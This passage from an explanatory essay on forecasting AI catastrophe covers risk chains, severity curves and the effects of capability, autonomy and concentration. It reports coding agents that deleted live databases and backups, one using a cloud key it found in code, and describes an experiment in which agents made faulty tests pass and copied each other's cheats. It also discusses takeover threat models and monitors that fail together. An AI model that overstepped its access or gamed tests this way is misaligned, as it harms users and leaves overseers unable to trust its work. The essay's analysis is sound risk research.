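Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the other end and ask how humanity might survive. They describe four ways:

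- Technical barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it extremely powerful.
- AI becomes extremely powerful, but its goals don't lead it to destroy humanity.
- People reliably detect and disable any AI that would destroy humanity.

Doom happens only if all four stories fail, so the forecaster multiplies their chances of failure. The paper works through several sets of subjective probabilities, and readers can substitute their own. If each story has a 50% chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, the risk of doom is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. The risk falls to 0.01% if each chance is 90%, and rises to 66% if each is 10%.

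Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, points out that the two methods tend to err in opposite directions. Carlsmith's chain gives a lower bound on the risk because it leaves out other routes to disaster, while survival stories give an upper bound because they leave out other ways to survive. One such omission, in Dung's example, is a world with many superhuman AI systems, where the aligned ones restrain the others. He recommends using both methods.

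Cappelen and colleagues accept this as a fifth story and agree that their method gives an upper bound, but they doubt that the bound is far too high. They compare the method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the reasons he might stay away, such as illness or a cancelled babysitter. The list is incomplete, but if he doesn't come, the reason will probably be on it. The analogy favors their method, because people know from experience why guests miss parties but have no experience of a species surviving superintelligence.

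The two bounds also have to refer to the same outcome and deadline. Carlsmith's estimate stops at 2070, whereas Cappelen and colleagues consider failures of alignment over thousands of years. If one method gives 5% and the other 40%, the gap might be due entirely to the longer period rather than to missing stories.

Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, gives a reason to doubt that survival stories provide an upper bound. She draws on Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), which contrasts a sudden AI takeover with damage to political and economic systems that builds up slowly until a shock causes a collapse. Banks similarly became less able to withstand a shock before the financial crisis, as they gradually reduced their cash reserves. If fairly weak AI can weaken a whole society in this way, humanity could reach a technical plateau and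 still not survive.

Cappelen and colleagues reply that their definition of a plateau excludes cases where the existing AI can cause extinction over hundreds of years. This fixes the logic but makes the probability of the first story much harder to estimate, because a forecaster must judge both whether AI progress will stall and whether the stalled technology will be safe for centuries.

Other critics disputed individual steps. Rory Svarc argued that conflicting goals need not lead to destruction, since countries with conflicting goals usually coexist. Cappelen and colleagues answered that countries deter each other because they have comparable power, and that humans would not have power comparable to a superintelligence's. Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred suggested that mass unemployment from rapid automation might provoke a ban on AI research. The reply was that the Luddites failed to stop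 textile machinery, and that workers who forced a ban in Europe would have little influence over China. Arguments like these can be reasons to raise or lower the probability of a step, but none of them shows what that probability should be.

### When the steps are uncertain

Carlsmith's 40% probability that safe systems will be difficult to build is a guess, and the true figure might be far higher or lower. Uncertainty like this has a surprising effect on the result of multiplying the steps' probabilities together.

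Suppose a chain has four steps. An analyst thinks each step's probability is equally likely to be 20% or 80%, depending on facts that nobody knows yet. Each step averages 50%, so the average risk is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. But the risk varies greatly with how many of the steps turn out to be at 80%:

| Steps at 80% | Chance of this | Risk of doom |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 16 | 41% |
| 3 | 4 in 16 | 10% |
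| 2 | 6 in 16 | 2.6% |
| 1 | 4 in 16 | 0.6% |
| 0 | 1 in 16 | 0.2% |

The median risk is 2.6%, less than half the mean. One low probability makes the product small, and a high one can't offset it because no probability exceeds 100%. The gap widens with more uncertainty. If each step's probability is equally likely to be 5% or 95%, the mean is still 6.25% but the median is 0.23%.

A minister considering the $50 trillion slowdown of AI development, which breaks even at a risk of about 6%, would adopt it if she used the mean and reject it if she used the median. She should use the mean if the slowdown removes a tenth of the risk in every case, because expected deaths depend on the mean. In the first example, the 1-in-16 chance that the risk is 41% accounts for two-fifths of all expected deaths, and the median does not reflect it. Because the median is below the mean, the risk is probably lower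 than the mean, which is a reason to pay for research that could reveal the true figure.

Bates applied this reasoning to real forecasts. He surveyed 42 readers of websites where people discuss AI risk, using a modified version of Carlsmith's chain. This version assumed AGI had been invented, set no deadline, and covered only AI that escapes human control. Multiplying the average answers gave a risk of 18.7%. He then built 5,000 synthetic forecasts, picking one respondent's answer at random for each step. Slightly more than half gave a risk below 3%, and about one in 20 gave a risk of 50% or more. His best single estimate was 1.6%.

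Much of the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% comes from the averaging method. The 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds, calculated by averaging the logarithms of the odds and converting the result back into a probability. This method gives very low forecasts a lot of influence. The ordinary mean of the same 5,000 forecasts is about 9.6%.

One critic used a bet on two coins to show how the geometric mean of odds can mislead. You win if both coins land heads. One coin is fair, and the other has either a 2% or a 98% chance of landing heads, with both equally likely. Your chance of winning is therefore either 1% or 49%, which averages to 25%, but the geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%. If the bet pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss, it is worth taking at any chance above 20%, so someone who relied on the geometric mean would turn down a good bet.

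Bates replied that the geometric mean has a good record for combining different people's forecasts, and that he cared more about the spread of results than about any average. Both points are reasonable, but neither justifies using 1.6% to calculate expected deaths. His statement that the risk is more likely than not below 3% doesn't depend on which average is used, but it depends on treating the steps as independent.

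Mixing different people's answers across steps assumes that someone who is wrong about one step is no more likely to be wrong about the next. Suppose one forecaster gives 10% to each of six steps and another gives 99%. Multiplying the steps gives total risks of one in a million and 94%. If we think one of them is right about every step, and that each is equally likely to be the one, the average risk is 47%. If we instead pick each step's answer at random from either forecaster, the average falls to 2.6%, because most of the mixtures contain several of the low answers.

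Bates called his method "incredibly brittle" when steps are correlated. After readers raised the problem, he kept each respondent's six answers together, which raised the geometric mean from 1.6% to 2.3% and the ordinary mean from 9.6% to about 17.3%. The correlation matters less to the minister's decision than the choice of average, because she would adopt the slowdown at either ordinary mean and reject it at either geometric mean.

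### Too many steps and too few routes

Dividing a disaster into more steps can make it look less likely. Six steps at 70% each give a risk of 12%, and twelve give 1.4%. Splitting a step shouldn't change the total, because a 70% step divided into two equal parts should become two steps of about 84%. But people often avoid numbers that high because they sound overconfident. They may also forget to assume that the earlier steps have happened. For example, their estimate of the chance that AI takes over should be much higher once they assume it is already seeking power and causing enormous damage.

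The estimate also depends on whether the chain lists what must go wrong for humanity to die out or what must go right for it to survive. If there are six steps and a person answers 50% to each, the first version gives a 1.6% risk of extinction and the second gives 98.4%. Anyone who presents a chain should therefore try writing it both ways, and worry if the answers are far apart.

Forgetting the condition can also make safeguards look better than they are. Suppose a monitoring system misses 10% of dangerous actions, and so does a human reviewer. Multiplying the two rates gives a combined failure rate of 1%. But if the reviewer relies on the same logs as the monitor, the reviewer might miss 60% of the actions that the monitor missed, and the combined failure rate would be 6%. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an October 2026 study of how safeguards might fail, warns that shared institutions,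 information and technical assumptions could make several protections fail together.

Missing routes make the total too low, which is the opposite of the effect of extra steps. Both routes in Growiec and Prettner's formula, for example, require an AI takeover. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* estimates the chance of existential catastrophe with and without loss of control, and finds the two comparable. If that is right, the usual chains may leave out most of the danger. Suppose people have a 20% chance of losing control, and catastrophe follows 10% of the time whether they do or not. A chain that runs through loss of control includes a risk of 2% and leaves out another 8%.

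*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the ways AI could lead to the killing of nearly everyone by who, if anyone, intended to kill: nobody, a state, another institution such as a company, an individual, or the AI itself. Every such event fits at least one of these categories, and assigning it to the first one that fits prevents double counting.

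Stories illustrate the categories. In one, nobody wants to kill anyone, but robots come to dominate the economy and the electorate, solar panels replace farmland, and most people starve. In another, robotics companies fight their own governments, and one company releases a pathogen after secretly vaccinating its staff. Solving alignment would not prevent this second outcome, because the company's AI could be perfectly obedient.

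The list is complete only in a limited sense. Someone who knows that a state might be responsible still doesn't know all the ways it could kill everyone, and Critch and Tsimerman deliberately leave out extinction through falling birth rates. They also don't estimate probabilities. But a government could check which of the five categories its policies address, and it would find that many proposals address only one or two.

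*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the American policy institute RAND, examines the final, physical step in the chain, whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate. It does not estimate how likely this is. Killing everyone is very hard because people are numerous, adaptable and widely spread. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave about 830,000 alive. The researchers could neither show that AI would be able to cause extinction by any of these means nor rule it out.

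RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* concludes that an AI would have to intend to cause extinction, control key physical systems, get human help while hiding its plans, and be able to keep running without people. Carlsmith's chain doesn't require most of this, because it ends with permanent disempowerment, which humans could survive. His 5% is therefore an estimate of disempowerment, not extinction, and a minister who multiplied it by eight billion lives would overstate the expected deaths.

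### Where to intervene

In a simple chain, halving the probability of any step halves the total, so a government should look for the step it can reduce most easily. Carlsmith's second step, the incentive to build powerful systems, would be hard to change because so many companies and countries want the benefits. Funding research that makes safe systems simpler to build might be far easier.

New evidence about some steps could change the total more than evidence about others. If evidence showed that Carlsmith's last step was certain, his total would rise from 5.1% to 5.4%, while the same finding about his third step would raise it to 12.8%. Bates concluded from his survey that the most useful question was whether people could contain an AI trying to take over. The respondents who called themselves experts gave a 76% chance that containment would fail, compared with 57% for the whole group.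 This explains a little over half of the difference between the experts' total of 29.6% and the group's 18.7%, rather than almost all of it, as Bates thought, because putting the experts' 76% into the group's chain raises the group's total only to 24.9%.

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for useful questions more systematically. For this Forecasting Research Institute project, they interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Participants first estimated the chance that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100. They then named earlier events, each at least 10% likely, that would change their estimate, and said by how much. The result is a tree in which each event makes the final outcome more or less likely.

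The team turned the answers into 75 precise forecasting questions, and eight superforecasters rated them. The rating measures how much of a person's uncertainty about extinction they would expect to lose by learning the answer. A dramatic event scores badly if it will almost certainly never happen. These were the highest-rated questions, along with the best one from existing forecasting websites:

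| Question | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|
| Does AI cause large-scale deaths, with an ineffectual response? | 6.3% |
| Do AI systems deprive many people of basic rights or assets by 2030? | 3.6% |
| How much revenue does deep learning bring in? | 1.7% |
| Do developers have to disable a power-seeking AI by 2050? | 1.6% |
| Do extinction-level pathogens become feasible? | 1.4% |
| Best question from existing websites, on aligning superintelligence | 0.3% |

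The questions are worded precisely enough to be used as warning signs. For example, the question about rights resolves as "yes" if AI systems in some country stop at least 5% of adults from voting in a national election, or freeze assets affecting at least 1% of the population for over a year. The experts also rated this question highly, but they cared more than the superforecasters did about whether anyone had built an aligned AGI.

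Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular ones from forecasting websites. This somewhat overstates the interviews' advantage, because the websites' users chose questions that interested them and weren't trying to predict extinction. There were also few raters, and they gave some answers in under a minute. Even so, the result suggests that an agency could learn much more from forecasters by choosing its questions carefully.

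Even the best question would leave about 94% of the uncertainty in place, and a government can hardly plan to wait for AI to kill large numbers of people before deciding what to do. An informative event also isn't necessarily a good target for policy, because McCaslin and colleagues didn't require the events in their trees to cause the outcome. For example, high revenue from deep learning might indicate rising danger, but taxing that revenue wouldn't necessarily reduce the danger.

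### From extinction to failures people can measure

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* proposes questions closer to what engineers can test, such as how often operators detect a specified dangerous behaviour in time, how often they stop it once they detect it, and how often an essential service recovers after AI disrupts it. Researchers can measure all three on present systems, although the results may not hold for more capable ones.

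The study also separates the chance of a catastrophe from the chance of recovering from it. Its formula is

P(existential) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(existential without a catastrophe),

where Q is the chance that humanity avoids a permanent loss after a civilisation-scale catastrophe. The last term covers a gradual loss of human control that never involves a disaster. The study gives no numbers, and it refuses to multiply factors such as capability and autonomy into one general score, because a zero for any factor would make the score zero. A model with no autonomy at all can still help a terrorist.

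The formula shows how a policy can reduce existential risk yet look like a failure if judged only by the chance of recovery. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10% and humanity would recover from nine in ten, so the existential risk by this route is 1%. A new safety law then prevents most of the milder catastrophes. The remaining ones are worse on average, so humanity would recover from only eight in ten. But the chance of a catastrophe has fallen to 4%, which lowers the existential risk to 0.8%.

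Engineers have long used similar methods, called probabilistic risk assessment, which became prominent during the Apollo space programme. For a nuclear plant, they trace the sequences of failures that could damage the reactor core, estimate the probability of each, and add protection where it would help most. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) offers a version for companies and regulators.

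The nuclear method works because engineers can divide a plant into pumps, valves and breakers with known failure rates. Nobody can divide a neural network into parts like these, and an AI system may fail in ways its designers never considered. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore ask assessors to trace paths from a system's abilities to harms in society, and to record the evidence and assumptions behind each path. Assessors give broad ranges for likelihood and severity, such as a factor of ten.

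Broad ranges reflect the uncertainty better than exact figures, but they become very broad when multiplied. If three steps each have a probability between 1% and 10%, the product could be anything from one in a million to one in a thousand. A regulator would learn little from that about whether the system is safe enough. Comparing two versions of the same system is easier, because most of the uncertainty applies to both. If the only difference is that a person must approve every payment in one version, and this stops half of the harmful ones in tests, the regulator knows that the risk by that path is about half as large in that version, even without knowing how large it is.

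Assessing systems one at a time can still miss risk that accumulates. Vredenburgh notes that each release of a slightly more advanced AI may add too little risk to justify caution, even though the whole series adds a great deal. If 100 releases each carried an independent 0.1% risk of catastrophe, a regulator might reasonably approve every one, but the combined risk would be 9.5%. Cappelen and colleagues respond that each release also makes later ones more likely because society comes to depend on AI, and that a regulator should count this as part of the release's risk. To do so, the regulator would need to set a limit for the whole series before approving the first release.

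## How losses change with capability, autonomy and concentration

A regulator who limits the combined risk of many AI releases has to decide which losses count. A 9.5% chance of an accident that kills 50 people might be acceptable for a technology as useful as AI, but the same chance of human extinction would not be. Many of the harms AI could cause fall between these two in size, and an extinction estimate doesn't include them.

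### The severity curve

A severity curve gives, for every size of loss x, the probability of a loss at least that large within a stated period:

S(x) = P(L ≥ x).

The curve never rises as x grows, because a disaster that kills at least a million people also kills at least a thousand. A p(doom) is a single point near the curve's right-hand end. The area under the whole curve is the expected loss.

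A regulator needs more than one point on the curve, because a policy can lower one part of it and raise another. Suppose a country's regional electricity companies each run their own control software, and a proposed rule would move them all to one carefully tested AI system. The chance of a blackout in at least one region this decade would fall from 50% to 10%, but the chance of a blackout in every region at once would rise from 0.1% to 1%. A regulator who considered only one size of blackout could approve or reject the rule depending on which size they chose. They need the curve with and without the rule, and an estimate of how much harm a blackout of each size would do.

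### Two points from an expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) helps to sketch such a curve for AI. Its founding report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes monthly surveys of the general public and of experts, including computer scientists, economists and technologists. The ninth survey, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, also covered superforecasters. Respondents estimated how likely an AI-driven event was to kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. According to LEAP's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

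The second point is the chance that AI kills more than 10% of humanity, or about 830 million people. For 2050, the median expert gave 1% if AI progresses slowly and 5% if it progresses rapidly. A reasonable figure in between is 2%, the weighted average if rapid progress has a one-in-four chance.

From the first point to the second, the number of deaths rises by a factor of about 17 million, while the probability falls only by a factor of 31. If the curve is a power law, like the one that fits the death tolls of terrorist attacks, then

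log(31) / log(17 million) ≈ 0.21,

and each tenfold increase in deaths divides the probability by 10^0.21, or about 1.6. On that line, the chance of an AI disaster that kills at least 5,000 people by 2050 would be about 24%, and the chance of one that kills at least a million would be about 8%. Disasters ten times as large would be only 38% less likely, so they would account for about six times as many expected deaths. Nearly all the expected deaths would then come from the very largest disasters, and only the size of the human population would keep the total finite.

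This slope is a rough guide at best, because the two questions differ in more than size. A cyberattack that did $100 billion of damage and killed nobody would count for the first question but not for the second. At $10 million a life, $100 billion is equivalent to 10,000 deaths, which is 200 times the first question's threshold of 50 deaths. If most forecasters were thinking about the money, the first point should be plotted at 10,000 deaths rather than 50, and each tenfold increase in deaths would halve the probability. The first question also concerned a single event, whereas the second counted deaths over any five-year period. We also can't tell from two points whether the curve bends between them.

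Another panel's answers produce a very different slope. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts spread their probabilities over five levels of severity, which is the closest anyone has come to eliciting a severity curve for AI. They gave AI with dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing harm at the top level, which began at a million deaths or $100 billion of damage, by late 2030. The study contrasts its results with earlier tournament forecasts of 0.01% to 0.35% for 800 million deaths by 2030. On a curve joining the 21.5% to the highest of those forecasts, the probability falls by a factor of about four with each tenfold increase in deaths.

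The two panels also disagree about smaller disasters. LEAP's experts gave a one-in-four chance that a major AI-driven event, if it happened by 2050, would happen by 2031. That implies a roughly 16% chance by 2031 of an event that needs only 50 deaths to qualify. The other panel gave a higher probability to its top level of harm, which starts at a million deaths, over a slightly shorter period. A likely reason is that this level also included harms that can't be measured in deaths or dollars, such as the collapse of democracy around the world. Regulators should be wary of drawing a single curve through answers from different surveys.

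Superforecasters may also have a steeper curve than experts. They gave the smaller disaster a higher probability than the experts did, but in the 2022 tournament their median for AI killing over 10% of humanity by 2050 was about a seventh of the AI experts'. If that gap has lasted, someone who had heard only the two groups' p(doom)s would wrongly expect superforecasters to think smaller AI disasters less likely too.

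### Capability

LEAP's institute asked for forecasts of global catastrophe under two descriptions of AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert's forecasts for a catastrophe caused by AI were:

| By | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio | Difference |
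|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 | 0.92 points |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 | 4 points |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 | 8 points |

The ratio is highest for 2030, probably because the scenarios describe AI in that year. An AI assistant has few ways to kill 800 million people by 2030, but even slow progress until then may lead to much more powerful systems by 2050. The difference in percentage points matters more to a policymaker than the ratio, and it is largest for 2100. Four extra percentage points of risk by 2050 amount to at least 33 million expected deaths.

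Both optimists and pessimists on the panel thought that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would reach 10% of humanity, because some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws first. If they are right, the chance of an enormous AI disaster depends partly on whether moderate ones happen first, and a world that had no moderate ones might be less prepared.

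The panel expected greater capability to increase small losses much less than the risk of catastrophe. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025. For 2031, the median expert forecast $46 billion under slow progress and $70 billion under rapid progress, an increase of 52%. The forecast risk of a global catastrophe by 2050 rises by 400%. Although this compares a yearly total with a probability, it suggests that the experts expect greater capability to flatten the curve as well as raise it.

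AI's estimated share of all catastrophic risk was also higher under rapid progress. For each respondent, LEAP divided the risk of an AI catastrophe this century by the risk of a catastrophe from any cause. The median share was about 67% under rapid progress and 30% under slow progress. Some respondents thought AI would be so involved in everything that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine. Part of the increase may therefore come from counting wars and pandemics that would have happened anyway as AI catastrophes.

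How the two scenarios combine into an overall risk depends on how likely rapid progress is. If q is that chance, the overall risk by 2050 is

5% × q + 1% × (1 − q).

An overall risk of 2% therefore implies a q of 25%, and an overall risk of 3% implies 50%. With a q of 25%, the overall risk would be about 0.3% by 2030 and 4% by 2100. These figures assume that every future matches one of the two scenarios, although progress could easily fall between them.

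A panel's median answers needn't fit this formula, even if every member is perfectly consistent. Here are three invented experts:

| | Risk if slow | Risk if rapid | Chance of rapid progress | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 1% | 2% | 25% | 1.25% |
| Eli | 0.5% | 5% | 10% | 0.95% |
| Fay | 4% | 20% | 50% | 12% |
| Median | 1% | 5% | 25% | 1.25% |

Putting the first three medians into the formula gives 2%, but the median overall risk is 1.25%, because the medians in each column come from different people. A government combining a panel's forecasts should calculate the overall risk for each expert, then take the median.

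Measurements of AI systems give some evidence of how fast capability is growing. METR tracks the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. It published a new analysis in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows tenfold every year.

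The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than their level. In March 2026, the leading model's horizon was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but that a plausible systematic error in the human task times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. A tenfold increase in the horizon also doesn't always represent the same progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) calculated that going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

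Time horizons also mostly cover software tasks that a computer can mark. Models do worse where success is a matter of judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

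AI's effect on AI research could matter more than any benchmark, since it determines how much faster progress might become, but outsiders can see little of the evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. A regulator trying to estimate q would need access to the redacted evidence.

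None of these measurements connects capability to deaths. The fivefold increase in the risk of catastrophe is the panel's opinion, and no one has observed enough AI disasters to check it.

### Autonomy

Autonomy is how much an AI system does without a person checking or approving it. A simple model of the loss from one failure has four parts: the rate r at which the system takes harmful actions, the average harm h from each, the time T until someone detects and stops it, and the reach R, which is the total loss the system is able to cause. Then

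L = r × h × T, up to a maximum of R.

A coding agent's reach, for example, covers every file and database it has permission to change.

AI agents act so quickly that T can be too short for a person to intervene. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, or about 470 a second. If the deletions were evenly spaced, a developer who stopped it after ten seconds would still have lost about 4,700 files. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports that another coding agent wiped a company's database in nine seconds in April 2026. Hardly anyone could notice, understand and stop a mistake in that time.

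Limiting reach would have helped more in the April case. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, explains that the agent was doing a routine task at a startup called PocketOS when it found a key to the company's cloud account in some code. It used the key to delete the live database and the backups. A backup that the agent can delete does not lower R. In July an agent mistook a live database for a test one, and the backups restored only part of the data, according to Antipov (2026) in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent with access to a production server that reportedly erased a television show's finished season.

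Slower failures can do more damage because people take longer to find them. People would quickly notice an empty database, but an agent that put the wrong dose in 100 medical records a day could go undetected for a year. By then it would have altered 36,500 records, and many of the backups would contain the same errors. News reports about sudden deletions probably give a poor idea of which failures do the most damage.

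Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* lists 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells data security products, so it has a commercial interest in agents seeming dangerous. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these cases either, because that would also require a count of the times agents worked without causing damage.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that the time horizon measures how hard a task is for people, and explicitly rejects reading it as how long AI can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks several times faster than people do. In Anthropic's measurements of Claude Code, as quoted by Ftrain, only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes, at a time when METR put the leading model's horizon at nearly five hours. Anthropic explains that METR tests models without human interaction, whereas in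 practice Claude stops to ask questions and users interrupt it.

How often people approve an agent's actions may be a better measure of autonomy than how long it runs. The Decoder reports, from Anthropic's data, that new users of Claude Code let it work without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from checking every step to watching and stepping in. That may be a sensible way to catch mistakes that unfold slowly, but it gives almost no protection when the damage is done in nine seconds.

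Better models can therefore lead to larger losses. Suppose a coding agent makes a serious mistake once in 100 sessions, and its user, who approves every step, loses ten files each time. A better agent makes such a mistake only once in 1,000 sessions, but by now the user has stopped checking and loses 10,000 files each time. The average loss per session has risen from 0.1 files to ten, but a regulator who counted only incidents would see a 90% fall and think the technology had become safer.

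### Reliance on a few models

Concentration can mean that many activities depend on the same few AI models, or that a few people control AI. The two often go together, but they can occur separately. If thousands of companies download the same open model, control is widely spread but they all share the model's flaws. One company could also run several very different models, which would reduce the shared flaws without spreading control.

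Suppose 1,000 hospitals, power stations and other sites use AI, and each has a 1% chance of a serious failure this year. The average number of failures is ten whether the sites use unrelated systems that fail independently or one system that fails everywhere at once. The severity curves are nothing alike:

| At least this many sites fail | Unrelated systems | One shared system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.996% | 1% |
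| 10 | 54% | 1% |
| 20 | 0.3% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰ | 1% |

With unrelated systems, the country will almost certainly have some failures in a year, but practically never 1,000. With a shared system, it will probably have a year with no failures, but there is a 1% chance that everything fails together.

If each failure does the same harm, the expected loss is the same in both cases. The shared system has the higher expected loss if working sites can help failed ones. For example, hospitals can take in the patients of ten failed neighbours, but not if every hospital fails at once. Suppose the country can absorb 50 failures without serious harm. Unrelated systems would then almost never cause serious harm, while the shared system would have a 1% chance of causing a disaster.

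Even a small shared risk makes it much more likely that every site fails together. If 90% of each site's risk comes from its own faults and 10% from a component that all the sites use, the average is still ten failures. But the chance of total failure is 0.1%, compared with practically zero for unrelated systems. Having 50 AI suppliers gives little protection against this if they all build on the same model.

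In the 2010 Flash Crash, a single large sell order and the trading programs that reacted to it wiped almost $1 trillion off the value of US shares, which recovered within half an hour. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses the crash as a precedent for gradual loss of control, because traders had spent years handing decisions to algorithms before the market fell in minutes. Those algorithms were different programs, but they failed together because each reacted to the others, so variety alone may not make systems independent.

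In November 2026, Vaid tested whether AI agents can influence each other in this way (*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*). Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions told them not to write code just to pass the tests, and to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent counted as cheating if its program passed the faulty test, for instance by returning the wrong answer that the test expected.

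7% of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their work, in which the system labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. 94% of agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. If we tested these agents one at a time and assumed they were independent, we would expect about one agent in a team of 16 to cheat, but about 15 would cheat after seeing an accepted cheat.

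Agents often copied a cheat even after it had been caught. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record cheated too. When a cheat had first been accepted, a note saying that an audit had reversed the decision cut copying from 96% to 68%. Warnings from honest agents worked much better if they came before the system had approved the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat with no label, while 82% copied one marked as accepted. A company that shares work among its agents should therefore check it thoroughly before marking it as accepted.

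Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of other agents that cheated grew from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. But when the networks moved to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

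These experiments were well controlled, but all the tasks were programming problems and nobody was harmed. Vaid tested six commercial models, but about 80% of the 20,111 agents were copies of OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, including all of those in the large networks. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. A network that mixed such different models might resist the spread, which would be an argument for variety, but the large networks didn't test this. The results are good evidence that agents' failures need not be independent, but they provide no estimate of how likely agents are to fail together at something dangerous.

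### Control by a few people

LEAP's institute asked experts how rapid AI progress would affect democracy. Two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, count as authoritarian on the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index. The median expert expected the number of authoritarian countries among the ten to stay about the same until 2040. Under rapid progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the other eight would become authoritarian, and a 5% chance that at least three would. Those who expected the most backsliding argued that AI strengthens surveillance, censorship and repression.

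It is hard to tell from these forecasts how much of the danger comes from AI. LEAP reports the expected number of authoritarian countries without assuming rapid AI progress, but it doesn't report the chance of two more without that assumption, so the 25% has no baseline. A country could also become authoritarian during rapid AI progress for reasons unrelated to AI.

The 272-expert study estimated an 18% chance that the centralisation of power through AI would cause catastrophic harm by late 2030. It defined this risk broadly, to include an unfair distribution of AI's benefits as well as the concentration of power. The severity scale, as published by MIT FutureTech, places "authoritarian lock-in" at the same level as a million deaths, though according to the study it might be closer to 100 million deaths. A permanent world dictatorship would be an existential catastrophe by many definitions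 even if it killed nobody, but a curve that counts only deaths would leave it out.

The usual explanation for why AI might concentrate power is that it could make rulers less dependent on other people. A government can't function if workers strike, soldiers refuse orders and citizens stop paying taxes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* cites the argument that these checks may weaken as AI replaces human work and judgement. This seems plausible, and it implies a threshold. A ruler who replaced half the country's soldiers would still depend on the other half, so replacing the last few might matter far more than replacing the first few thousand.

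People who fear concentrated power want many groups to have advanced AI, so that they can hold each other in check. People who fear terrorists and careless developers want few groups to have it, because each additional holder is another that might cause a disaster. Both arguments can be right at once. Suppose each holder has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe through misuse or carelessness. Each also has a 5% chance of wanting to seize total power, but can succeed only if no other holder opposes it. With these invented figures and independent holders, the risks are:

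| Holders | Catastrophic misuse | Seizure of total power | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 5% | 5.1% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 0.25% | 0.45% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 0.01% | 0.31% |
| 10 | 1% | almost zero | 1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | almost zero | 63% |

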